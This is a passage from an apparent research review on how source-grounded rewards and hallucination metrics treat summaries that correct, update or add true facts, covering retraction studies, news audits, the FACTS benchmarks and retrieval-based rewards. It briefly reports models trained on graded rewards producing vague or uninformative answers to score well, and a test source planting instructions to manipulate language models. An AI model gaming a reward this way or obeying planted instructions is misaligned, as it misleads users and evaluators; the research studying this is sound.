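A summary that adds nothing to the article can still mislead readers if the article contains an error, is out of date or leaves out something important. A support reward then gives that summary a higher score than one that corrects, updates or completes the article's information.

### Three cases and their scores

The table shows scores for summaries of three short invented articles. The support reward here is the share of the summary's claims that the article supports. Each article has two questions based on it, and the coverage reward is the share of these that a reader of the summary would answer as the article does.

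| Article | Summary | Support reward | Coverage reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong:** a misprint says that Juncker's plan covers 12,000 more asylum seekers (really 120,000) | Repeats 12,000 | 100% | 100% |
| | Corrects the number to 120,000 | 50% | 50% |
| | Leaves the number out | 100% | 50% |
| **Outdated:** a 2024 article calls Francis the pope and reports his speech on migration | Repeats both facts | 100% | 100% |
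| | Adds that he died in April 2025 | 67% | 100% |
| **Incomplete:** an article reports that a drug halved the risk of a heart attack in a trial | Repeats this | 100% | 100% |
| | Adds that the risk fell from two in 1,000 to one in 1,000 | 67% | 100% |

In the first case, a summariser that corrects the misprint loses half of either reward. The article contradicts the new number, and a reader who relied on the summary would have their answer to the question about it marked wrong. The scorer receives the same two texts whether or not 12,000 is a misprint, so it cannot make an exception. A summariser may have learned the real figure from other news stories, but training on either reward would make it less likely to use that figure. Leaving the number out avoids the falsehood without lowering the support score, though a coverage reward penalises the omission.

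The update about Francis is unsupported because a 2024 article cannot mention a death in 2025. A scorer that penalises only contradictions would accept the update, but it would probably reject "Leo XIV is pope", which conflicts with the article. The same problem arises when a journal retracts (formally withdraws) a research paper. If the scorer receives the original text, "the journal has retracted this paper" is unsupported.

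In the third case, the summary is accurate, but "halved" may suggest a much larger benefit than one heart attack avoided per 1,000 people. If the article gave the two risks and the summary omitted them, a coverage reward could include a question about them and lower the score. Here the article omits them too, so questions based on it cannot detect the omission.

Roit and colleagues give a real example of a summary that adds context missing from the article. Their anchor model wrote that a company's operating profits had fallen "for the second year in a row", while the article mentioned only the latest fall and a warning from the year before. Even if the phrase was true, an entailment reward would penalise it.

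### Retracted papers

Several studies have tested whether language models notice that a paper has been retracted. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) collected 217 widely discussed papers, most of them retracted and the rest with corrections or other recorded concerns. They gave ChatGPT 4o-mini each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the quality of the research. None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the papers received relatively high scores.

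The model had only the abstract and what it had learned in training, which ended in October 2023, before some of the retractions. In a second test, Thelwall and colleagues asked the model whether 61 claims from the retracted papers were true. It answered positively two-thirds of the time, including for at least one claim that other research had refuted more than a decade earlier. A retraction does not prove that a claim is false, but this result suggests that the model's training was at fault as well as the text it received.

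Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, avoided the problem of timing by using 161 prominent papers that journals had retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the estimated end of the models' training data. He gave three models the titles and abstracts, without internet access, and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models wrongly answered "no" for 82% (GPT OSS 120B), 84% (Gemma 3 27B) and 88% (DeepSeek R1) of the papers.

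The models had learned about some of the retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average. But the reason they usually gave for answering "no" was that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. Thelwall infers that they had only searched the text and had not used what they had learned.

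A separate set of papers in the study happened to include three whose titles began with "RETRACTED:". When the models received the full text of these papers, eight of their nine answers were correct. This suggests that developers could address the problem simply by adding the journal's retraction notice to the article before a model summarises it. A support reward would then accept a summary that mentions the retraction, and a coverage reward could include a question about it.

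Tools that search the web do not always find a retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five recent ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and they asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight papers. Three tools designed for researchers did not answer all five correctly for any paper. Depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 papers appeared without a warning in the overviews or article lists.

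Labenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the tools had failed to retrieve the notices or to use them. They suggest that the research tools may rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. The three studies show a failure that a source-grounded reward would not correct, but they do not show that such a reward caused it, because none of them examined how the models had been rewarded in training.

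### Outdated facts and missing context in news answers

The largest recent audit of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and judged 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing, at 31%, for example when the cited page did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20% and missing context in 14%.

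Outdated information was one of the most common kinds of inaccuracy, but it had different causes. In one answer, Gemini misrepresented its source, writing about Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility although the White House page it cited had the correct information. In another, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 when it stated that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford".

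A support reward should penalise Gemini's error, because the source contradicts it. It would probably accept Copilot's, because an article from 2006 supports the claim that a trial is under way. Copilot's answer was wrong partly because retrieval found a page almost 20 years old, and partly because the answer left out the date.

The 14% figure for missing context is harder to interpret. The journalists judged whether a non-expert would have enough information to understand the answer, but they did not separate context the source lacked from context the assistant left out. A source-grounded reward could help only with the second.

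The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between that round and the BBC's part of the 2025 audit, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and the share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%. The comparison is rough, because the two rounds used different versions of some assistants and covered only 362 and 237 answers. It also cannot show whether training, retrieval or something else caused the improvement.

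### Reporting what the article claims

A defender of strict faithfulness could reply to all three cases that a summary can explicitly attribute its claims to the article, with a phrase such as "the article claims". The sentence is then correct even if the article is wrong.

For the misprint, the wording "the article gives the number as 12,000" is exactly what a fact-checker studying the article needs. But someone who wants to know how many people the plan covers will probably still believe the number is 12,000, since nothing marks it as less reliable than the other claims. Adding "the article claims" to every sentence would not help, because readers could no longer use the phrase to tell doubtful claims from sound ones.

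Attribution works better for outdated articles if it includes the date. "In 2006 the BBC reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford" is true, and the date shows the reader that the information is old. This wording can earn a support reward if the scorer receives the date with the article. But a date does not reveal a retraction. One paper that Thelwall discusses reported superconductivity in near-ambient conditions, and the journal *Nature* later retracted it. A summary could correctly attribute the finding to a paper in *Nature* and still give the reader no reason to doubt it.

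Attribution does very little to supply missing context. "The article reports that the drug halved the risk" leaves the same impression as "The drug halved the risk." Attribution can even make matters worse, as one answer in the EBU and BBC audit shows. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France segment by name but did not mention that it was satire. Radio France's evaluator objected that the answer spread false information under the broadcaster's name. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

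A developer who wants attribution would also have to reward it separately. If the article supports a claim, a support reward should give about the same score to "the plan covers 12,000 people" and "according to the article, the plan covers 12,000 people".

### Summarising several articles

When a summary draws on several articles, attribution can show the reader that something is in doubt. If one article gives 12,000 and another 120,000, the summary can report both numbers with their sources, and every claim in it has support. A second article can also be more recent or supply context that the first lacks. But the summariser still has to decide which sources to rely on when they conflict.

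*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a method that removes unreliable sources before writing the final summary, without knowing the correct answer. It divides the sources at random into two groups. A language model summarises each group and splits the summary into separate claims. The model then checks whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address the claims from the other group. Whoever writes a web page therefore cannot choose the claims used to judge it.

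The score for a pair of sources is

(agreement on the same claim) − (agreement on two different claims)

averaged over the claims. A source's final score is its average over all the other sources. Suppose half of the claims are true. Two sources that are always right agree on the same claim every time, and their verdicts on two different claims match half the time, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that contradict everything also agree on the same claim every time, but their verdicts on different claims always match too, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. The subtraction removes agreement that does not depend on what the claim is.

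More generally, the expected score for one claim is

2π(1 − π) · α₁α₂ · η₁η₂

where π is the probability that a claim is true, α is the probability that a source takes a position on it, and η is how much more often the source supports true claims than false ones. If the other sources are informative on average, a source gets its highest expected score by reporting accurately. Jiang and colleagues hope that this will give publishers a reason to be accurate, because only sources that score above a threshold (0.06 in the experiments) can appear in the summary.

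They tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, and 1,299 from ClashEval, which covers topics such as news and drugs. For each question, a Gemini model wrote seven sources. Five gave the correct answer, though one of them included few details. The sixth gave a plausible wrong answer, and the seventh combined a wrong answer with instructions meant to manipulate language models. The table shows how often the final summary gave the correct answer.

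| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary of all seven sources | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| New summary from claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

Two deliberately corrupted sources out of seven made most of the ordinary summaries wrong. This is partly because the model followed the planted instructions, so the test does not measure how readily it would repeat a false statement without them. The experiment also did not train the summariser, so it does not test a reward.

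The correct sources were also always in the majority, which is when agreement is most useful. The formula assumes that sources make mistakes independently. If seven newspapers copy the same misprint from a news agency, they agree on 12,000 just as they would if it were true. Suppose an eighth newspaper prints the correct number, 120,000, and agrees with the others on nine claims out of ten. Under the same assumptions as before, it scores about 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, while the seven score about 0.5 with one another. The eighth newspaper stays above the threshold, but the other seven still contradict its number.

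Jiang and colleagues accept this limit. If ten sources state one thing and an otherwise similar source states the opposite, they see no reason to prefer the single source based on agreement alone. Outdated articles can also form such a majority. Just after a new pope is elected, most articles that a search could find would still name his predecessor.

One proposal is to remove near-duplicate sources and give more weight to those with a record of reliability. Removing duplicates helps with copied agency stories, but not with articles that reporters wrote separately from the same mistaken press release. Weighting by reliability could favour the one correct newspaper, but the record of reliability has to come from outside the articles.

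## The same limit in the measurement of hallucination

Researchers often measure how much a summariser hallucinates by checking each claim against the article, as a source-grounded reward does, and counting the claims that the article does not support. "European Commission President" and "European Council President" each add one to this count. The rate therefore measures how far a model departs from its articles, but not how often it misinforms people who read the summaries. Many readers of the reported rate will not notice the difference, because "hallucination" has come to mean both unsupported claims and false ones.

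### From "unsupported" to "false"

In 2022, Ji and colleagues defined a hallucination as text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. The source depended on the task. In summarisation it was the article, and in dialogue it was the earlier conversation, sometimes with added reference material. Question answering had no standard definition, but researchers mostly treated knowledge of the world as the source, so an unfaithful answer was a false one.

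Chatbots made this situation common, because people often ask them questions without supplying any text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes how two surveys from 2023 widened the definition of hallucination to include factual errors. One, led by Lei Huang, divided hallucinations into failures of factuality and of faithfulness. The other, led by Yue Zhang, listed conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output and with established facts.

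Bang and colleagues object to this change. They define hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or input. Factuality is agreement with the world, and testing it requires an outside authority that may be hard to find or open to dispute. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 states that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. After the 2024 Games in Paris this is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. In another example, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars. If a user asks where the document says the Games took place and the model answers "Paris", it has hallucinated, even though the Games were in Paris.

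They keep the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but change their meanings. Intrinsic hallucinations now include anything the input does not support, and extrinsic ones are inconsistent with the training data. The table applies three definitions to the Juncker titles, assuming the training data gives his office correctly.

| Definition | "European Commission President" (true) | "European Council President" (false) |
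|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues (2020) | Extrinsic hallucination | Extrinsic hallucination |
| Bang and colleagues (2025), read literally | Intrinsic hallucination | Both intrinsic and extrinsic |
| Anything false about the world | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

The 2025 definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute because they assume most advanced models were trained on it. Two of their three new tests measure how well a model recalls Wikipedia, and the third uses questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. But a researcher might also use Wikipedia to check whether an answer is true, so in practice the recall tests come close to measuring factuality.

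*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the new terms and uses RAGTruth to test for intrinsic hallucination. RAGTruth's annotators also marked additions that might be true, which Maynez and colleagues would call extrinsic. The paper's "intrinsic" rate therefore counts different kinds of error from an "intrinsic" rate in a 2020 paper on summarisation.

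The choice of definition can change the hallucination rate considerably. Of the 2,838 entities that Cao and colleagues labelled in BART's summaries, 917 (32%) disagreed with the article or went beyond it. Counting only false entities as hallucinations excludes 441 true additions and lowers the rate to 17%, assuming that the intrinsic hallucinations were all false and the articles were correct.

Counting unsupported claims as hallucinations can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose one model adds 20 facts that are absent from the articles in 100 summaries, of which 2 are false, and another adds 10, of which 6 are false. The first model ranks worse because it makes twice as many unsupported claims, even though the second makes three times as many false ones.

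Google DeepMind's (2024) announcement of the FACTS Grounding benchmark contains both meanings. It opens with the concern that language models can "hallucinate" false information, but the benchmark measures a different property, whether responses are accurate "with respect to given inputs".

### Summaries checked with and without outside evidence

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tests how much the choice of evidence matters. It compares human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The automatic checks use 11,499 source texts from five datasets, and people also rated summaries of 1,820 of those texts.

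Those raters ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. They rated the human summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent.

The researchers then checked the summaries with four programs: FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore. Each program splits a summary into short claims, looks for evidence about each one, and gives a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of claims with support. SAFE runs up to five rounds of Google searches per claim. VeriScore first discards opinions and other statements that no one could verify. GPT-5.4 split the summaries and judged the claims in all four programs.

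In the main run, the programs could use both the source text and the web, and the human summaries scored higher than the models' by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13. The researchers then repeated the checks with the source text alone. The table shows these second results, averaged over the four programs.

| Dataset | Outside information in the models' prompt | Human summaries | Average of five models | Difference |
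|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSum (Chinese web novels) | Forbidden | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| SciNews (research papers, for general readers) | Explanations invited | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| DiverseSumm (several news articles on one event) | Forbidden | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| VISTA (recorded conference talks) | Forbidden | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EurLexSum (EU legal texts in 24 languages) | Forbidden | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

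On SciNews, all five models scored higher than the human writers. When the programs could use the web, the human score rose to about the level of the other datasets, although the paper shows the size of the increase only in a chart. The human summaries in SciNews are news articles about research papers. Their writers explain terms and supply background that a specialist would not need, and a check against the research paper alone counts this material as unsupported even if it is correct. The models lost fewer points because they followed their sources more closely.

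Earlier studies had concluded that language models hallucinate less than people when summarising. The researchers attribute this conclusion partly to checks that use only the source, and SciNews is an example of how such a check can produce that result. But on the other four datasets, the human summaries still scored better even when the check used only the source. The prompts for those datasets also forbade the models to add information, so counting a true addition as an error was consistent with the task. The SciNews prompt, by contrast, asked for brief definitions and, where useful, an analogy.

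The human writers had not seen any of these prompts, because their summaries came from the original datasets. Since the models might have seen those summaries in training, the researchers also paid people to write 24 new ones for each dataset, following the same prompts as the models. On SciNews, the human lead in faithfulness then grew from 0.37 to 0.45 points on a five-point scale. The human raters were allowed to consult outside references, so this comparison does not show whether the new summaries would also have fallen behind the models in a check against the paper alone.

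The recovery on SciNews may have another cause. A web search for a claim from a published news article can find that article, which would support the claim whether or not it is true. The researchers describe two changes to the original programs: using GPT-5.4 throughout and adding the source text to the evidence. Neither change would keep the human summary out of the search results. The scores without web search do not have this problem.

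In the run without web search, the human score on SciNews might have been even lower if FaStFact had looked for evidence for every claim. It skips this step when the language model is at least 99.5% confident in a label, so GPT-5.4 could have accepted some well-known facts from memory.

The researchers argue that the SciNews result arises because people more often add background on purpose, while models more often invent it. Average scores cannot confirm this, but comparing the runs with and without web evidence claim by claim would give an estimate of how often additions by people and by 2026 models are true. A claim that fails against the source but passes with web evidence is probably a true addition, and one that fails both times is probably false.

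In a case study, the researchers gave the five models the text of the paper itself, which was unpublished when the models were trained, and asked for an abstract. They list eight errors in the results. For example, GPT wrote that Claude came closest to the human writers, but GPT itself did. Claude counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven, and Gemini called FaStFact "FactCheck". Most of the eight errors contradict the paper, and none is a true addition. But the researchers looked for errors by comparing the abstracts with the paper, and their prompt forbade claims that went beyond it. The case study shows that recent models still misreport a document, but it too leaves open whether their additions are less accurate than people's.

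### Benchmarks that score grounding

A response is grounded if the supplied text supports every claim in it that needs support. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely reported test of groundedness. The test has 1,719 tasks, about half of them private. Each task consists of a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, such as to answer a question or write a summary, and an instruction to use only the document.

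Language models judge the responses and fail any that contain an ungrounded claim. They also reject responses that avoid the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" when the user wanted the reasons. This prevents a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing, and it lowered scores by 1 to 5 points. The model being tested must keep to the document even if the document conflicts with what it has learned, so the correct answer for the document about the Olympics would be "Mars".

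*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same tasks but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. It also adds three other tests, including FACTS Parametric, which consists of short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. The table shows some results from December 2025, and all the models in it now have successors.

| Model | Grounding | Questions answered from memory |
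|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro have almost the same grounding score, but Gemini 3 Pro answered more than twice as many questions correctly from memory. Across all 15 models in the full results, the rank correlation between the two scores is about 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

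A high grounding score shows that a model usually keeps to a document when told to, and still answers the request. It does not show whether the document is correct, or how often the model's additions would be true if it made any. Jacovi and colleagues state that they do not test knowledge of the world. The questions in FACTS Parametric do not measure how often such additions would be true either, because Cheng and colleagues kept only those that five other models had all failed to answer. A model may do badly on such obscure facts and still be right about the job titles it adds to news summaries.

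The judges' errors also affect the scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply the following counts.

| Judge | Accepted, of 252 responses that people rated grounded | Accepted, of 68 that people rated ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 |

The final score averages the two judges. At these rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, so the leading score of 74.2% may be closer to perfect than it looks. However, the rates probably vary between models, because a model that never produced a grounded response would score about 42% at these rates, and o3 scored less than that.

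Google DeepMind (2025) reports the average of all four tests as a single FACTS Score, although the tests treat additions differently. In the image test, the judge penalises claims that contradict the image, a list of known facts or common knowledge, so a true addition can pass even though it would fail the grounding test.

Vectara, which developed the HHEM detector, has a benchmark that covers only summarisation. If HHEM works as intended, it treats the true and false Juncker titles as equally unsupported.

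Grounding benchmarks can be defended in the same way as strict faithfulness, because people who use a tool to read documents need it to report what the documents contain. In one FACTS task, the model receives an analysis of how US courts treat medical marijuana cases and must say what the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded. A model that added a ruling from memory would violate its instructions and misreport the analysis.

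The rule also separates reading from recall. Jacovi and colleagues took their documents from the web, so the models may have seen some of them in training. That training does not directly teach the skill the rule tests, which is drawing every claim from the document provided.

This defence justifies the test, but not using its score as a general measure of truthfulness. Cheng and colleagues note that practical tasks, such as analysing a financial report, usually require both grounding and knowledge of the world. Readers of a lay summary of a research paper need explanations, so a grounding score could favour the less useful of two accurate summaries.

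### How labels pass into scorers

Labels from article-only checks can influence rewards, because developers use them to choose and train scorers. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one such set of labels, MSumBench, which covers 2,250 summaries of 150 documents in English and Chinese. For each sentence of a summary, one language model argues that the document supports it and another argues that it does not. A third checks both arguments against the document. Three human annotators then read the arguments and label the sentence.

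The people and the models work from the document, so a sentence with either Juncker title should be labelled unfaithful. Min and colleagues use these labels as the correct answers when testing language models as evaluators. An evaluator that uses outside knowledge of who led the Commission to accept the true title loses as much credit as one that accepts the false title.

A developer who picks a scorer by its results on such a test will tend to pick one that ignores whether additions are true. Jacovi and colleagues chose their judges' prompts in a similar way. They tried seven prompts with each judge on 402 human-labelled responses and kept the prompt whose verdicts best matched the labels.

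A classifier trained on the labels learns to estimate the probability that an annotator would label a summary as supported by its article. If the annotators follow the rule, this probability is close to zero whichever title the summary gives. By the two-worlds argument, their labels contain no information about which office Juncker held, so a summariser trained on the classifier's rewards cannot learn this from them.

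Annotators may not always follow the rule. Suppose that 20% of them accept the true title because they recognise it, and 5% accept the false one. A classifier that reproduced these rates would give the two versions entailment probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4. Under the earlier formula with α at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the true title by the fourth power of this ratio, or 256. A little leniency among annotators could therefore give the summariser a strong preference for true titles. But the classifier could favour true titles only for people whose offices it had learned, and its knowledge would become outdated.

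MSumBench's annotators often disagreed about faithfulness. Their agreement was 0.58, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure does not show whether they accepted true additions more often than false ones, and no one has measured this in MSumBench.

RAGTruth's extra label for additions that may be true partly solves the problem. A developer could leave those additions out of the training data so that the classifier does not learn to reject them. But the label does not show which of them are true, so the classifier would not learn to reject the false ones either. To teach it the difference, annotators would have to check each addition against another source and record what they found.

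## Rewards that check claims beyond the article

A scorer needs information about the world, as well as the article and the summary, to prefer true additions to false ones. This information may come from earlier training, a database or the web. If E is this extra evidence, the reward becomes R(x, y, E). When Juncker's and Tusk's offices are swapped between two possible worlds, the article and the summary stay the same but E can differ, so the reward can favour the true title in each world.

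### Evidence from a model's predictions

Cao and colleagues judge an added name by how well language models can predict it. They hide each entity in a summary and calculate two probabilities for it. The prior probability comes from a BART model that is given only the rest of the summary. The posterior probability comes from a model that was trained on XSum and is also given the article. False additions tend to have low prior and posterior probabilities, while true additions usually have a high posterior probability. For example, a model trained on BBC news should assign a much higher probability to "European Commission" than to "European Council" in "___ President Jean-Claude Juncker".

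A classifier then uses the two probabilities and whether the entity occurs in the article to compare it with the 20 most similar entities that people have labelled. It judged truth correctly for 91% of entities, compared with about 85% for a rule that calls every entity true. It was weaker on additions. In a separate test, it recognised only 56% of the false additions, and only 61% of the entities it labelled as true additions were correctly labelled.

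The summariser learns from the journalists' reference summaries, not from summaries it writes itself. If the classifier labels an entity false, the entity's tokens receive a reward of −2 or −4, depending on the version. For every other token, the reward is the probability that an ordinarily trained summariser assigns to it. A true addition that is absent from the article is therefore not penalised if the classifier recognises it as true.

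The facts journalists added were presumably mostly true, so many of the entities the classifier labels false in their sentences are probably correct facts that the models could not predict. Penalising these entities can still help, because a summariser that learns to include such facts will have to guess them for new articles.

| Training | Entities judged true | True additions, as a share of all entities | Share of additions judged true |
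|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 21.4% | 55% |
| Penalty of 2 | 90.1% | 24.0% | 71% |
| Penalty of 4 | 92.5% | 22.4% | 75% |

The last column follows from the other two if every entity judged false was an addition. There would be no reason to expect this rise from a reward that cannot distinguish true additions from false ones. Overlap with the journalists' sentences fell slightly at the lower penalty, where ROUGE-1 went from 45.1 to 44.6, and fell further at the higher penalty, to 43.0.

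However, the classifier that supplied the reward also produced these scores, so they would rise even if the summariser had only learned to write names that the classifier wrongly accepts. Two other metrics, FEQA and DAE, also improved, but they compare the summary with the article and cannot confirm that facts the summary adds are true. The classifier's scores correlated weakly with one set of human judgements of factuality, at 0.27, though this was better than the other metrics in the comparison.

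Much of the classifier's knowledge also came from XSum, whose articles end in 2017. It could not have learned from them who succeeded Juncker in 2019, so it might label the new president's title false in a later summary.

### Facts from a knowledge base

Developers can update a database without retraining a model. *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (Dong, Wieting and Verga, 2022) uses Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities. One link connects the village of Wimblington to the county of Cambridgeshire.

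The articles in XSum contain 40.1% of the places named in their reference summaries. Including everything one Wikidata link away from an entity in the article raises the figure to 59.8%. A second link adds only 0.4 points but increases the average number of facts per article from 790 to 5,365. Links cannot account for the remaining places, partly because Wikidata is incomplete.

Dong and colleagues use these facts to correct summaries rather than to compute a reward. A T5 model writes a summary, a program hides the names in it, and a second model with access to Wikidata fills them in. In one case, T5 wrote that a fire at a recycling centre was in Oxfordshire. The article mentioned Wimblington, and the second model changed the county to Cambridgeshire, where Wimblington is.

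After the correction, the rate at which place names absent from the article matched the journalist's choice rose from 68.7% to 73.4%. The rate fell from 80.0% to 76.1% for people and from 66.8% to 50.1% for organisations. These rates count a different but correct name as an error, so annotators also compared the names from before and after the correction. In 288 judgements, they preferred the new name in 26.7% and the old one in 22.3%, and found neither factual in 31.3%.

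A reward could use the same links to credit added facts that Wikidata supports. It would accept Juncker's title if the database recorded his past offices, but a check against only current office-holders would reject it. Dong and colleagues describe this problem with the US presidency. Wikidata listed Joe Biden as president, but the news summaries dated from before his term.

### Retrieval for explanations only

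Many additions are explanations, such as what a drug does, and a scorer needs ordinary text to check them. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) studied this problem in summaries of medical research for the general public. Annotators labelled 2,740 sentences from 200 human-written summaries and classed 44% as explanations that add something to the research abstract. About two-thirds of these explanations could not be verified directly from the abstract.

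The PlainQAFact metric first classifies each sentence as a simplification of the abstract or an explanation. It then generates questions from the sentence and compares the answers with those that another model finds in the evidence. For a simplification, the evidence is the abstract alone. For an explanation, it also includes passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The final score is

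(s · n_s + e · n_e) / (n_s + n_e)

where s and e are the average scores for simplifications and explanations, and n_s and n_e are the numbers of each.

To test the metric, You and Guo had GPT-4o write a false version of each summary. They used AUROC to measure how well the metric separated the accurate summaries from the false ones (guessing would score 50%). For summaries made up only of explanations, adding the outside passages raised the score from 72.7% to 81.0%. For complete summaries, the score was 94.3% without retrieval, 93.2% with retrieval for every sentence and 96.4% with retrieval for explanations only. Unnecessary retrieval can therefore make a check worse, probably because irrelevant passages lead to wrong answers.

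But QAFactEval, an existing metric that uses only the abstract, also scored 96.4% on complete summaries. On summaries written by language models, which a reward would have to score, PlainQAFact scored only 66.1%, compared with 81.6% for QAFactEval. You and Guo attribute this partly to unreliable labels in that dataset.

Some of PlainQAFact's errors would matter in training. For example, a true sentence describing a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square scored badly because the retrieved passage was about wound dressings, which led the model to answer with a kind of gauze. The metric also often overlooks numbers, so a summariser trained on it could invent them with little penalty. It takes longer to run than an entailment classifier. You and Guo present PlainQAFact as a tool for evaluation and diagnosis, and do not use it to train a summariser.

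### Rewards based on web pages

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses retrieved evidence to train models on a related task, answering open-ended questions. The researchers call their method a binary retrieval-augmented reward. They took real requests to chatbots, searched Google with an existing answer to each, and saved up to ten web pages per request. In training, a search program selects the eight passages from these pages that are closest to the model's new answer. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with these passages and gives 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise.

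A score of 1 is described as meaning that the answer is entirely correct, but the rule also allows claims that none of the passages mentions.

On two tests of long answers, the share of incorrect claims from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. These tests were stricter than the reward because they counted a claim as correct only if the evidence supported it. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model mostly dropped claims that were wrong or that the evidence did not support.

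Chen and colleagues compared this binary reward with a graded one, VeriScore, which is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. The graded reward reduced incorrect claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but it lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the quality of answers, from 54.7 to 42.2. With the binary reward, the score was 53.9. Scores for reasoning and coding changed little under either reward.

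Suppose an answer makes eight true claims and two false ones, giving it a graded score of 0.8. Adding ten obvious or irrelevant truths raises the score to 0.9 without fixing either error. The binary score stays at 0 until the model removes both errors. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained on VeriScore did tend to write vague, general text.

The training algorithm, GRPO, adds to the problem by scaling rewards by the group's standard deviation, which can make a difference between 0.90 and 0.92 as strong a signal as one between 0 and 1. If every answer in a group passes the binary check, there is no difference to magnify and only the anchor penalty affects training.

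Quality still fell when Chen and colleagues turned the graded VeriScore into a binary reward, giving 1 to any answer that scored above 0.5. They attribute their own reward's result to combining a binary score with a check of the whole answer. Their reward also needs a strong enough anchor penalty, because with a weak one the model earned high rewards by writing short, uninformative answers.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat missing evidence in the opposite way. They train one model on separate tasks for faithfulness and factuality. In the faithfulness task, the model receives a long document and a question about it, or sometimes a request for a summary. In the factuality task, the model receives only the question, and only the judge sees the documents containing the answer. In both tasks, the main part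 of the reward is 1 if the documents support every claim in the response and 0 otherwise. The judge's instructions are to label a claim unsupported unless it finds a clear supporting passage, and not to use its own knowledge.

The two rules give different results for Juncker's title when the evidence does not mention his office.

| Retrieved evidence | Rule | True title | False title |
|---|---|---|---|
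| States that he is Commission president | Reject only contradictions | Accepted | Rejected |
| States that he is Commission president | Require support | Accepted | Rejected |
| Does not mention his office | Reject only contradictions | Accepted | Accepted |
| Does not mention his office | Require support | Rejected | Rejected |

Requiring support protects better against invented details but can also remove more true ones. In one version of the training by Wang and colleagues, the share of correct claims from a Qwen3 model rose from 89.9% to 97.3% on LongFact, which tests long answers written without a document. The average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7, which implies that the number of correct claims fell from about 20 to 14. On FACTS Grounding, which provides a document, the number of supported claims fell from about seven to four.

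The comparison with Chen and colleagues is loose because Wang and colleagues used different tests and removed the anchor penalty, which may also explain some of the shortening. Replacing their binary reward with a graded one made only a slight difference, so the advantage of binary scores may depend on the rest of the method.

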